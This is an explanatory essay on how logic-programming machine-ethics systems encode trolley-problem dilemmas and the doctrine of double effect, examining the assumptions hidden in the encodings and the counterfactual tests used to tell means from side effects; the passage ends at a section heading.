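# How logic-based machine ethics programs encode moral dilemmas, and what the encodings assume

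## The trolley cases and the logic used to encode them

Machine ethics is the study of how computer programs might judge or choose actions on moral grounds. In the branch that uses formal logic, researchers write a moral principle as a set of rules, describe a situation in the same language, and run a program that derives whether an action is permissible. Since 2007, many of these situations have been trolley problems, thought experiments in which an agent can save several people only if one other person dies. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, wrote a separate program for each dilemma. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, used one model of the world for both pushing a person in front of the trolley and switching the trolley to another track. From 2017, Selmer Bringsjord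 and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu proved verdicts in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with operators for belief, intention and obligation.

In each of these projects, a programmer first writes a scenario encoding, which specifies the people, the starting facts, the available actions and what each action causes. The program takes that description as given, so its verdict may come from the moral principle or from something the programmer put in or left out. A reader cannot tell which from the output alone.

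### The cases, the doctrine and the survey verdicts

The philosopher Philippa Foot started the discussion in 1967 with the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between five workmen and one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander and compared it with two variants. In the switch case the driver has fainted, the trolley is rolling towards five people, and the bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case only a heavy weight can stop the trolley, and the only one within reach is a large man leaning over the railing, whom the agent could shove. The loop case returns to the switch but bends the side track round until it rejoins the main one. Turning the trolley now saves the five only because the body of the one person stops it. (Thomson adds that the bodies of the five would stop a trolley going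 straight on, which keeps the choice at five deaths or one.)

Thomson tried testing whether an agent uses the one person to save the five by asking whether the agent could still save the five if that person vanished just before the agent acted. The agent could do so at the switch, but not on the footbridge or in the loop. Thomson nevertheless thought the bystander may turn the trolley in the loop, since an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference, and concluded that using a person could not explain the cases. Programs that apply the doctrine of double effect still need a means test like Thomson's, a procedure for deciding whether a harm is a means to the good result or a side effect of it.

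The doctrine itself holds that a harm may be permissible as a proportionate side effect but not as an intended means. Berreby and colleagues use four conditions, all of which an action must meet:

1. The act itself is morally good or indifferent.
2. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad effect.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad effect.

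Throwing the switch meets all the conditions, but pushing the man fails those on means and intention, although it saves the same number. Each condition also leaves the programmer something to decide. Berreby and colleagues treat pushing in itself as morally indifferent, whereas Thomson held that shoving a man infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm. Another difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness, is finding a principled line between a death that is part of the agent's means and one that is only very closely connected to them. An encoding must therefore include a rule for deciding whether the agent on the footbridge needs the man's death or only his bulk on the rails.

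Older formulations of double effect require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, one traditional version requires agents to attain the good effect without the bad one if they can, and plausible modern accounts require a search for less harmful alternatives. A program can search only the actions in its encoding. Philosophers also disagree about whether double effect explains the trolley cases. Some treat intuitions about the paired cases as proof that the distinction between means and side effects guides moral judgment, while others deny that the doctrine permits turning the trolley.

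Programmers in this field have mostly used surveys of ordinary people to choose the judgments their programs should reproduce. For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues presented trolley cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website. Of those who saw the switch case first, 89% judged it permissible to turn the train; for the footbridge case, the figure was 11%. But the two cases differ in several ways. For instance, pushing the man involves physical contact and creates a new threat, while the switch redirects an existing one. The researchers therefore wrote two cases that were more alike. In both, a switch sends the train onto a side track where a heavy object will slow it and give the five people time to escape. In the first, the heavy object is a man, and in the second, a man stands in front of it. Approval was 56% for the first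 and 72% for the second, a reliable difference but much smaller than the one between switch and footbridge (an effect size of 0.17 against 0.78).

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a later and far larger survey, with 70,000 participants. The table compares both surveys with the verdicts that Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted their programs to return.

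| Case | Hauser and colleagues: act is permissible | Awad and colleagues: chose to act, country average | Target for Pereira and Saptawijaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 89% | 81% | Permissible |
| Footbridge | 11% | 51% | Impermissible |
| Loop (man is the heavy object) | 56% | 72% | Impermissible |
| Man in front of the heavy object | 72% | not asked | Permissible |

Pereira and Saptawijaya took their targets, including two further cases with a footbridge and a switch, from Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007). Mikhail proposed that people unconsciously apply two legal rules, a prohibition on intentional battery and the principle of double effect. The loop target has the weakest support. Mikhail found 48% in favour of turning the trolley, and majorities in both surveys above approved of turning it.

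The footbridge figures are not directly comparable, because Hauser and colleagues asked what was morally permissible, while Awad and colleagues asked what the man in the picture should do. The samples are a further problem, since about a third of Awad and colleagues' self-selected participants were young, college-educated men. But the order of the cases was the same in all 42 countries, with people most willing to act in the switch case, less willing in the loop case and least willing in the footbridge case. A program that returns only "permissible" or "impermissible" has to draw a line somewhere in that order, and the surveys do not establish where.

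### A five-line program for the switch case

The program below is a minimal version of the switch case. It is not taken from any of the published systems, but it has the same components. Each rule has the form `conclusion :- conditions`. A comma between conditions means "and", and a rule without conditions is a fact. Words that start with a capital letter are variables.

```
on(five, main).  on(one, side).  working(switch).  alive(five, 0).  alive(one, 0).
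throw :- working(switch), not wait.      wait :- not throw.
route(side) :- throw.                    route(main) :- not route(side).
dies(G) :- on(G, Track), route(Track).
alive(G, 1) :- alive(G, 0), not dies(G).
```

The top line lists the facts that five people are on the main track, one is on the side track, the switch works, and everyone is alive at time 0. The next line gives the agent two options, throwing the switch or waiting, and makes `working(switch)` a precondition of throwing, meaning a fact that must hold before the action can occur. The effect rules come next and define what an action or event brings about. Throwing the switch sends the trolley to the side track, and a trolley kills whoever is on the track it takes.

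`alive` has a time number because being alive is a fluent, a fact that can change over time. Under the inertia rule in the last line, anyone alive at time 0 is still alive at time 1 unless the program derives that person's death. `on` has no time number, so the encoding can't represent someone stepping off a track.

Larger encodings usually state inertia once for all fluents. Many do so in the event calculus, a logic in which events start and end fluents, and fluents otherwise persist. Berreby and colleagues, who credit this logic to a 1986 paper by Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, use the rule `holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T)`, slightly shortened here, where `clipped(F, T)` means that an event ends fluent F at time T.

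The `not` in these rules is negation as failure, which differs from negation in ordinary logic. `not dies(five)` succeeds when the program cannot derive `dies(five)`, without any proof that the five survive. New information can therefore remove old conclusions, which logicians call nonmonotonic reasoning. For example, suppose the trolley has a second car that breaks loose and runs straight on. Adding the fact `route(main)` to represent this removes the conclusion `alive(five, 1)`, even when the agent throws the switch.

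Negation as failure also makes some rules circular. The agent throws the switch if there is no proof that it waits, and waits if there is no proof that it throws. Answer sets, also called stable models, resolve this circularity. Each is a self-consistent set of conclusions that the program supports. In one candidate set, the agent throws the switch, the one dies and the five live. The first step in checking it removes every rule instance with a `not` condition that the candidate contradicts. These are the rule for waiting, the rule that keeps the trolley on the main track, and the rule that keeps the one person alive. The second step deletes the remaining `not` conditions, which the candidate satisfies. The third step derives everything that follows from the rules that are left, which is that the agent throws the switch, the trolley takes the side route, the one dies and the five live. This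 result equals the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set.

Working through the program by hand in this way gives exactly two answer sets. In the first, the agent throws the switch and the one person dies. In the second, the agent waits and the five die. Deleting `working(switch)` leaves only the second. A candidate in which the agent throws the switch and all six live fails the check because it omits the one person's death, which follows from the rules.

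The encoding so far contains no ethics. A simple way to add some is an integrity constraint, a rule that discards any answer set in which its conditions hold. The constraint `:- dies(one)` leaves only the answer set with waiting. Adding `:- dies(five)` leaves no answer set, because the two constraints together forbid every death and each option kills someone.

### Five assumptions inside "closed world"

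Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a report republished as a book chapter in 1978, set out the closed-world assumption, under which a system takes a statement to be false if it finds no proof of it. Reiter's example is an airline database. If it has no entry connecting Vancouver and Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, the system concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, the missing entry would leave the matter unknown, and someone would have to enter every connection that does not exist. The closed-world assumption avoids that work. In an example from the section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the user of an electrical system reports only the switches that are up, and the program takes the rest to be down. But Reiter said plainly that the assumption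 presumes total knowledge of the domain, and that a person with gaps in that knowledge is not entitled to make it.

Reiter's rule, which takes any statement without a proof to be false, can produce contradictions. Suppose an encoding contains only the statement that the one person is on the side track or on the bridge. Neither location can be proved, so a system that applies the rule takes both to be false, which contradicts the encoding. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in consistent databases whose clauses each contain at most one positive statement. Answer set programs handle the "or" by producing a separate answer set for each location.

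Keith Clark's chapter "Negation as Failure", also from 1978, gave the practice a logical reading in which the rules for a conclusion are taken to list every way it can come about. On that reading, a person in the five-line program dies if and only if the trolley takes that person's track, which rules out any other cause of death.

People often speak of "the" closed-world assumption in trolley programs, but at least five different lists may be complete or incomplete:

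| List taken to be complete | Trolley example |
|---|---|
| Facts | No fact places anyone on the side track, so the track is clear. |
| Effects | No rule mentions derailment, so a trolley that turns at full speed stays on the rails. |
| Preconditions | Throwing requires a working switch and nothing else, so a padlock on the lever makes no difference. |
| Options | The encoding has no action for shouting a warning, so the bystander can only throw or wait. |
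| Individuals | The encoding names no passengers, so the trolley is empty. |

An encoding can get one of these assumptions right and another wrong, because different rules encode them. In the program by Berreby and colleagues, one rule treats the list of facts as complete by making a fluent false whenever the program cannot derive it. A separate rule treats the list of preconditions as complete by making an event possible unless one of its listed preconditions is missing. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, calls completeness of individuals the domain closure assumption, which holds that the individuals in the database are all and only the ones that exist.

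The entries on effects and preconditions involve two old problems in artificial intelligence. The first is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of an action has to specify both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged. With *m* actions and *n* fluents, that can require up to *m* × *n* separate statements of non-effects, such as that throwing the switch does not move the man on the bridge, repair the brakes or wake the driver. Inertia replaces all those statements with one default, which is that a fluent keeps its value unless a listed effect changes it. If the programmer forgets to list an effect, the program therefore derives, without qualification, that the action has no such effect.

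The qualification problem concerns the preconditions of actions. Endlessly many things could prevent an everyday action, such as rust, a padlock, a broken linkage, or an agent who faints, so no programmer can list them all. The usual solution is again a default, which assumes that the action works unless a listed obstacle prevents it. Neither this problem nor the frame problem covers options or people missing from the encoding. For example, if the programmer never thought of shouting a warning, that option will be missing however carefully they handle inertia.

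Survey designers face the same difficulty and try to exclude unstated facts through the wording of the scenario. Hauser and colleagues wrote that the banks were too steep for the five to get off the track in time, and told participants to answer solely from the information provided. In the switch case of Awad and colleagues, the runaway vehicle is an empty boxcar, so there are no passengers to consider. Some participants added assumptions anyway. Hauser and colleagues collected justifications from 597 people who had approved of the switch and rejected the push, and set aside 267 of them as blank or as resting on added assumptions. Some wrote that a man's body cannot stop a train, others that the five would hear it coming, or that the agent could sacrifice himself instead. Because the count includes the blanks, it gives only an upper limit on how many people added assumptions. Still, these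 participants were disputing the lists of effects, facts and options they had been given. Thomson had already allowed for the same kind of doubt, writing that the bystander runs a moral risk because the five might be Mafia members in workmen's clothing who have tied the one to the track.

### Elaboration tolerance and three changes to the switch case

*Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) uses its title term for how easily an encoding can take in new facts or changed circumstances without being rewritten. The example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The standard encoding reduces each situation to the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the near bank. This gives 32 states, which a student can search by hand. But the encoding cannot represent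 a pair of oars, a bridge or a leak, any of which a human reader can take in from one extra sentence.

McCarthy prefers additive elaborations, which are changes made only by adding new sentences. He calls changing an existing formula "education by brain surgery". If a program has only one puzzle to solve, as a program built for one dilemma does, nobody can say what counts as cheating. In the extreme case, the program just prints the known solution. McCarthy's remedy is to require a program that can handle a whole set of variants.

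Three small changes to the switch case make such a set:

1. The side track is empty.
2. Six people stand on the side track.
3. The side track loops back to the main track, and only the body of the person on it stops the trolley.

If the side track is empty, throwing the switch harms no one and should be clearly permissible. Hauser and colleagues used a clear side track in one of their control questions, and only 2.7% of participants failed a control. To represent this case in the five-line program, the programmer deletes `on(one, side)`. Worked out by hand, the answer set in which the agent throws the switch then contains no deaths. But this requires editing the existing program rather than just adding a fact to it. If the programmer had written `on(one, side) :- not absent(one)`, adding the fact `absent(one)` would have been enough. McCarthy observes that which changes an encoding tolerates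 depends on which parts of it the programmer left as defaults.

With six people on the side track, the condition of proportion fails, since throwing the switch would kill more people than it saves. Replacing `one` with `six` in the two facts that mention it makes the program derive `dies(six)` when the agent throws the switch. The program still cannot determine that this outcome is worse than the alternative, because `five` and `six` are labels that no rule connects to numbers. For the change to alter a verdict, the encoding needs facts about group size and a rule that compares the sizes.

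The loop is the most revealing change, because a programmer can add it and get no error and no effect. Put `loops_back(side)` into the program and, apart from that extra line, both answer sets stay as they were, since no rule uses the new fact. Thomson's question then gets the wrong answer. Remove the one person, throw the switch, and the program still derives that the five survive, when in fact the trolley would come round and kill them. A repair takes one more fact, `heavy(one)`, and two rules:

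```
route(main) :- route(side), loops_back(side), not blocked(side).
blocked(side) :- on(G, side), heavy(G).
```

Now the five survive only if the one is there to stop the trolley, so a means test based on Thomson's question will class the one's presence on the track as necessary to the rescue. Thomson, the survey majorities and a strict reading of double effect differ on whether the agent may still throw the switch.

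## 2007 to 2017: a separate program for each dilemma

In 2007 Pereira and Saptawijaya, computer scientists in Portugal and Indonesia, encoded six trolley cases in ACORDA, a system for prospective logic programming. A prospective logic program works out what would follow from each of its possible actions before it selects one. They wanted to build a toolkit for writing any chosen moral rule "as declaratively as possible", meaning that the programmer states the rule and the system derives its consequences.

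ACORDA makes a decision in three stages. It first computes the answer sets that result from adopting the available actions. These actions are represented as abducibles, which are hypotheses that a program may adopt to see what follows. Integrity constraints then discard every answer set that contains an intentional killing. Finally, preference rules compare the number of deaths in the remaining answer sets. The constraints encode double effect's ban on harm as a means, and the preferences encode its proportionality requirement. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira later likened the constraints to people's quick emotional resistance to using someone as a means, and the preferences to slower reasoning about which outcome is best.

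### The bystander program

Bystander is Pereira and Saptawijaya's name for the switch case. Their program for it, in the longer journal version of the paper and with shortened names, describes the situation like this:

```
side_track.   on_side(john).   human(john).
option(watch).
straight :- do(watch).
end(die(5)) :- straight.
option(throw) :- side_track.
turns :- do(throw).
kill(1) :- human(X), on_side(X), turns.
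end(saved, ni_kill(N)) :- turns, kill(N).
```

The facts in the top line put a human called John on a side track. `option(A)` makes an action available, and `do(A)` means the program has adopted it. A further declaration, omitted here, makes watching and throwing mutually exclusive. If the agent watches, the trolley goes straight and the outcome is `die(5)`. The five people appear nowhere in the facts, so a programmer who wanted four people on the main track would have to edit this rule. If the agent throws the switch, the trolley turns and kills a human on the side track. The outcome is then that the five are safe and there is one non-intentional killing, written `ni_kill(1)`.

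The moral principle takes a few more rules:

```
observed :- end(X).
observed :- end(X, Y).
:- not observed.
intentional :- end(saved, i_kill(N)).
:- intentional.
```

The first constraint discards any answer set without an outcome, because the program could not compare it with the others. The second discards any answer set whose outcome is labeled `i_kill`, for intentional killing. The preference rules then compare pairs of answer sets. If watching leads to N deaths and another answer set reaches the goal with K non-intentional killings, the program drops watching when N is greater than K, and otherwise drops the other action.

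In the bystander case, both answer sets pass the constraints. Watching leaves five people dead and throwing the switch leaves one, so the program eliminates watching and selects throwing the switch, as Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted.

Tracing the printed rules by hand gives a different result for an empty side track. If we delete the two facts about John, the side track still exists, so throwing the switch is still an option and still turns the trolley. But `kill(1)` requires a human on the side track, and no rule derives `kill(0)`. Without a `kill` fact, the program cannot derive that the five are safe, or any other outcome, so the first constraint discards the answer set. Watching is the only option left, and the program lets five people die when it could have saved them without killing anyone.

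With six people on the side track, the program makes the opposite mistake. Each of the six satisfies the rule for `kill(1)`, but an answer set can contain that conclusion only once. The program therefore derives one death, compares it with five and throws the switch, killing six people to save five.

*Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, a short companion paper by Pereira and Saptawijaya, replaced John with a head count so that more than one person could stand on the side track. The fact becomes `on_side(1)`, again with shortened names, and the rule becomes `kill(N) :- on_side(N), turns`. Worked through by hand, the program now watches when given `on_side(6)` and throws the switch when given `on_side(0)`, both correctly. The programmer still has to count the people and write down the zero. Leaving the fact out, the natural way to describe an empty track in a closed world, brings the old failure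 back. With five people on each track, the program watches because a tie counts against switching. That fits the version of double effect that Pereira and Saptawijaya quote, which requires a greater good, but Berreby and colleagues' fourth condition would accept a tie.

### The footbridge program and the intentional label

The footbridge program keeps the rules for watching and replaces the rest:

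```
near(john).   human(john).   heavy(john).
option(shove(X)) :- near(X).
on_track(X) :- do(shove(X)).
stops(X) :- on_track(X), heavy(X).
kill(1) :- human(X), on_track(X).
kill(0) :- object(X), on_track(X).
end(saved, ni_kill(N)) :- object(X), stops(X), kill(N).
end(saved, i_kill(N)) :- human(X), stops(X), kill(N).
```

Shoving John puts him on the track, where he stops the trolley because he is heavy and dies because he is human. The last rule then derives `i_kill(1)`, and the constraint against intentional killing discards the answer set, so watching is the only option left. If the agent shoves a rock instead, the rule before the last one derives `ni_kill(0)` and the answer set is kept.

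Neither label has any meaning in ACORDA. No rule in the program mentions an aim, a plan or a belief, and the two outcome rules differ only in whether a human or an inanimate object stops the trolley. The programs for the loop, the man in front of a heavy object and the two remaining cases contain the same pair of rules with slightly different names. The bystander program has no rule for `i_kill`, so no fact a programmer adds about the track or the people on it can trigger the constraint against intentional killing.

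In the two remaining cases the agent stands next to a switch connected to a footbridge. In Drop Man the switch drops a heavy man from the bridge into the trolley's path. In Collapse Bridge it brings down the bridge itself, which is heavy enough to stop the trolley, with a man standing on it. Pereira and Saptawijaya also added versions of the footbridge and loop cases with a rock, to see how well the moral rules coped with other options. They reported these results:

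| Case | Left after the constraints | Left after the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | throw; watch | throw |
| Footbridge, man and rock both in reach | shove rock; watch | shove rock |
| Footbridge, either man or rock in reach | watch (man); watch (rock); shove rock | watch (man); shove rock |
| Loop, man on left side track, rock on right | throw to right; watch | throw to right |
| Loop, either man or rock on one side track | watch (man); watch (rock); throw (rock) | watch (man); throw (rock) |
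| Man in front of heavy object | throw; watch | throw |
| Drop Man | watch | watch |
| Collapse Bridge | throw; watch | throw |

All of these agree with the target verdicts, including the loop verdict that survey majorities did not share. Pereira and Saptawijaya knew the six targets when they wrote the rules, so the agreement shows mainly that the code works as they intended, although they present it as a match with laboratory findings about people.

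The third row also needed a special rule. That version of the program does not specify whether a man or a rock is next to the agent, so some answer sets describe one situation and some the other. Working through the general preference rules by hand shows that they give the wrong result here. They reject the answer set in which the agent stands beside the man and watches five people die, because in a different answer set the agent has a rock and can save everyone. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore replaced the general rules with one that discards an answer set if people die while a rock is near. This gives the right results, but the rule is written specifically for a rock and would not work for a sandbag.

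The fifth row has the same structure, and its printed program has another problem. Its outcome is `save(5)`, but the definition of intentional killing applies only to outcomes called `save_men`. As printed, the constraint would never apply, and the program could send the trolley into the man. The reported results show that this did not happen, so the listing probably differs slightly from the code that produced them.

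### A heavy man in front of the rock

In the man-in-front case, the program's facts put a heavy rock on the side track and a human called Jack in front of it. A trolley that turns kills the person in front of the object, and anything heavy on the side track slows the trolley. Because the rock slows the trolley, the outcome is `ni_kill(1)` and the program throws the switch.

In Pereira and Saptawijaya's story for this case, the man stands on the side track, but the program places only the rock there. Suppose a programmer adds `on_side(jack)` and, since the story doesn't give Jack's weight, `heavy(jack)`. Tracing the rules by hand shows that the program now derives that Jack, like the rock, slows the trolley. Because Jack is human, it also derives `i_kill(1)` alongside `ni_kill(1)`. The constraint discards that answer set, so the program selects watching, and five people die. Adding only one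 of the two facts would not change the outcome.

The new verdict is wrong by the standard the program is meant to apply. The rock would stop the trolley whether or not Jack was there, so the agent is not using him. The program applies the label `i_kill` because a human could have stopped the trolley, and it cannot determine whether the rescue depended on Jack.

Collapse Bridge does not have this weakness. Adding `heavy(john)` for the man on the bridge does not change its verdict, because in that program only the thing connected to the switch can stop the trolley. Two programs with the same outcome rules thus treat a heavy man caught up in the rescue differently because their programmers happened to write the rule for stopping the trolley differently.

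### Triple effect in the loop

Most moral philosophers think the agent may turn the trolley in the loop case, according to a 2008 article by Michael Otsuka that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect offers a reason, by distinguishing acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because a harm will occur. Turning the trolley onto the loop removes the first threat to the five but creates a second, from the other side. The agent turns it because the man's body will stop it before it reaches the five, but need not be aiming to hit him. Someone who pushes a man off a footbridge does so in order to make the trolley hit him, so triple effect forbids this, as double effect does.

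Pereira and Saptawijaya encoded the distinction in a third version of the loop. The side track either has a man on it or is empty. If it is empty, the agent can throw the switch and then shove a man onto the track. The program labels the outcome `standing_hitting` if the man was already there and `placing_hitting` if the agent put him there. It now defines intentional killing as `intentional :- end(saved, placing_hitting)`. The constraint therefore rules out shoving, and the reported final results are to throw the switch if a man is already on the track and to watch if the track is empty.

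None of the printed preference rules produces that last step. They compare numbers of deaths, and `standing_hitting` has no number. On the empty track, watching and throwing without shoving both end in five deaths, yet only watching appears in the final results. Pereira and Saptawijaya must have used another rule for this case.

They also describe a way to explain the difference that relies less on labels. ACORDA can inspect an answer set, checking whether something is true given the actions already adopted, without adopting any more. If the man is already on the track, inspection alone confirms that he is an obstacle. If the track is empty, he becomes an obstacle only when the program adopts the extra action of shoving him. However, the constraint that determines the verdict still uses the label.

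Each definition of intentional killing works only with the programs written for it. Working through the rules by hand shows that if the footbridge program uses the triple-effect definition, shoving John passes the constraint, because that program never derives `placing_hitting`. Shoving also passes in the third loop program if it uses the double-effect definition, because that program never derives `i_kill`. Pereira and Saptawijaya say that both doctrines forbid shoving a man off the footbridge, but a user who swapped one doctrine for the other would have to relabel the outcomes to get that result.

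### Berreby and colleagues' objection, and a reply

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) counts two independent groups that had implemented the doctrine. The second, Berreby and colleagues, had criticised the first in their 2015 paper. Their main complaint is that the programmer gives the program the answer it should work out. By writing `i_kill` or `ni_kill` into an outcome, the programmer states whether the outcome satisfies the moral rule, and the constraint only has to match the label. They add that the conditions of the footbridge rule (a human, a stopped train and a killing) include nothing about intention and could equally describe an unintended death, as in the man-in-front program with a heavy Jack on the track.

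A second complaint is that every new dilemma needs a new program, even when it has much in common with an earlier dilemma. This repeats work and lets the programs become inconsistent, as those for Jack and for John on the collapsing bridge did.

The footbridge program infers, step by step, that a shoved man lands on the track, stops the trolley and dies. Berreby and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that these programs merely state the relationship between an action and its consequences. The programs do not, however, share a general description of trolleys and tracks. Each has its own rule for who dies, which is why the footbridge program can derive `kill(0)` and the bystander program cannot.

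The best defense of Pereira and Saptawijaya is that five of their six programs share the same pair of outcome rules. The programmers therefore wrote one rough means test, under which a killing is intentional if a human stops the trolley, instead of deciding case by case which killings to call intentional. The five verdicts follow from that test and the facts. Pereira and Saptawijaya also point out that moving between their first two loop versions requires changing only the model's description of the facts. The constraint against intentional killing stays the same in all the double-effect cases.

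In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira say that they take moral theories "off-the-shelf" and leave new ones to philosophers and psychologists. By that standard, a program can succeed without explaining what makes a killing intentional. The chapter also reports the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's argument that intention usually only seems to determine whether an act is permissible, because people confuse permissibility with whether the agent decided well. If Scanlon is right, a program can judge permissibility without representing intentions, though `i_kill` is then a poor name for its label.

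Another program by Saptawijaya and Pereira is closer to the toolkit they had in mind. A robot must rescue a princess from a castle by fighting one of two guards, a giant spider or a human ninja. Its chance of survival is 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja. Only the moral rules change as the story proceeds. At first, a utilitarian rule allows only fights with a chance of survival above 0.6, so the robot fights the ninja. The princess then forbids killing humans, which leaves no permitted fight, and the robot gives up. When she adds a knight's rule, which requires a rescue at any risk, the robot fights the spider and dies.

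That is the separation of facts and principles that Berreby and colleagues ask for, but it was easy to achieve because none of these rules depends on telling a means from a side effect. Their objection does hold for the trolley programs. These state the principle's constraint and preferences declaratively, but they include the means test in each description of the situation, and the reversal in the man-in-front case shows that the test is too rough to apply safely to new facts.

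### The counterfactual test

Pereira and Saptawijaya later developed a means test that doesn't need the labels. Suppose an action achieves a goal and also causes harm. If the goal would have failed without the harm, the harm was a means, and double effect forbids the action. If the agent would have reached the goal anyway, the harm was a side effect. The test is close to Thomson's question, but it removes only the harm, not the person.

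The Association for Logic Programming's *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* described the test two months before Berreby and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2015, so the test was not a response to that paper. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* gives the fullest account, and their 2016 book *Programming Machine Ethics* also covers the test. The book kept the older programs too, and its chapter *Modeling morality using logic programming* again uses ACORDA for the trolley cases. Some of their other programs add probabilities for cases in which nobody saw what the agent did. Welsh predicted in a review, *Luís Moniz Pereira & Ari Saptawijaya, Programming Machine Ethics*, that the book would feature prominently in any future history of the field.

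The procedure follows three steps that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed for evaluating counterfactuals, but without Pearl's probabilities:

1. Start from the observation that both the harm and the goal occurred, find the action that explains them, and hold that action fixed.
2. Block the harm. Every rule that concludes the harm gets the extra condition `not make_not(harm)`, and the program then gains the fact `make_not(harm)`.
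3. Check whether the goal still follows.

Pereira and Saptawijaya built the QUALM system to carry out these steps. It uses the well-founded semantics, which gives each program a single model. Where answer sets might offer several alternatives, this model leaves some statements undefined.

Their first examples are two bombings from the literature on double effect. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war, and a tactical bomber destroys a military target, which ends the war but also kills civilians nearby. In the terror program, the war ends because the enemy is afraid, and the enemy is afraid because civilians have died. Blocking the deaths prevents the war from ending, so the deaths were a means. In the tactical program, the war ends because of the damage to the target, so it still ends when the deaths are blocked.

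Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*, give an example that bears more directly on the objection, because the verdict changes within a single program. An agent diverts a trolley on a foggy day and takes the side track to be straight. When the fog lifts, the agent sees that it loops back towards the five. With names shortened, the rules are:

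```
turned :- divert.
hit(Y) :- turned, on_side(Y).
saved :- track(straight), turned.
saved :- track(loop), hit(Y), heavy(Y).
track(straight) :- foggy.
track(loop) :- not foggy.
foggy.   on_side(man).   heavy(man).
```

These rules describe the agent's knowledge. Read as a description of the world, they would have the fog straightening the track.

The harm is `hit(man)` and the goal is `saved`. In step 1, `divert` explains both. Step 2 adds the blocking condition to the rule for `hit` and asserts `make_not(hit(man))`, so the program can no longer derive that the trolley hits the man. In step 3, the program still derives a straight track from `foggy`, and a trolley that turns onto a straight track spares the five. The goal follows without the harm, so hitting the man was a side effect and diverting the trolley is permissible.

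When the fog lifts, the fact `foggy` is removed from the program. Because the program can no longer prove `foggy`, negation as failure makes the track a loop. The only rule for `saved` that can still apply requires the trolley to hit something heavy, and step 2 has blocked the only available collision. The goal no longer follows, so the collision was a means to it, and double effect forbids diverting the trolley. Changing one fact about the track reverses the verdict, and no rule in the program contains a moral label.

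Pereira and Saptawijaya then use the program to let the agent justify the earlier decision. They ask whether the five would have survived if the agent had known about the loop and left the trolley alone. With `divert` removed, the program cannot derive `saved`, so leaving the trolley alone would have been no better for the five, and the decision was permissible given what the agent knew at the time.

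The fog program also handles some of the changes that the ACORDA programs could not. Working through it by hand correctly gives a rescue in which the trolley hits nobody when the straight side track is empty, and no rescue when the loop is empty. The man-in-front case requires lifting the fog and adding a heavy rock to the side track beside the heavy man. If the collision with the man is blocked, the trolley still hits the rock and the five still survive, so the man's death remains a side effect.

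This answers the complaint about labels. The programmer now has to write down what would stop the trolley, which someone else can check against the story, and the program works out from this whether the harm was a means. It also partly answers the complaint about separate programs. Each bombing has its own program, but Pereira and Saptawijaya say this was "solely for clearer presentation", and merging the two sets of rules by hand leaves both verdicts unchanged.

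But the test covers only one condition of double effect. The fog program does not count deaths, so with six people on a straight side track, it would class all six collisions as side effects and not rule out throwing the switch. A complete judgment would also need something like ACORDA's preferences.

The programmer also chooses which harm to block, and this choice can determine the verdict. In the loop case, Pereira and Saptawijaya block the collision with the man. Suppose that, after the fog has lifted in the fog program, the programmer adds the rule `dies(Y) :- hit(Y)` and blocks the man's death instead. Working through this version by hand shows that the trolley still hits him, his body still stops it, and the five still survive. His death now counts as a side effect, so the program permits the action it previously forbade. This is the problem of closeness, which the test leaves the programmer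 to resolve.

A similar problem arises when either of two harms would be enough to achieve the goal. In another of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and the civilian deaths caused by either are enough to frighten the enemy and end the war. To get the expected verdict that the bombing is impermissible, the programmer has to know to block both countries' killings at once, as Pereira and Saptawijaya do. If the programmer blocks only one country's killings at a time, the other's still end the war, so each set of deaths looks like a side effect and the bombing is judged permissible.

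For triple effect, the test also checks whether the trolley would have hit the man if the agent had not pushed him. In the ordinary loop nobody pushes him, so the program finds no support for the collision depending on a push, and triple effect permits turning the trolley. If the agent has to push the man onto an empty loop, the collision depends on the push, and triple effect forbids the act.

Pereira and Saptawijaya extend the fog story with a harder case. The man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart from a bridge onto the track, unaware that a heavy man is inside. They conclude that triple effect permits this. Part of their argument is that pushing the man cannot explain the collision, because the program contains no fact placing him on the bridge. But he is on the bridge, inside the cart, and once the programmer adds that fact, the rules allow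 the agent to push him directly and this part of the argument fails. The version in Saptawijaya and Pereira avoids this problem. It keeps the push of the cart in the background and removes only the imagined push of the man, and the trolley hits him with or without that imagined push.

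## 2015: one model of the world for pushing and switching

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, computer scientists in Paris, wanted a program that did not need the moral labels they criticised in ACORDA. Their program has two layers. The lower layer, which they call "entirely ethics-free", describes the tracks, the train and the people, and derives what happens after an action. It covers both classic cases in one model, because the agent can either throw a switch or push a person off a bridge. The upper layer contains the rules of double effect and applies them to the results.

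### The tracks and the events

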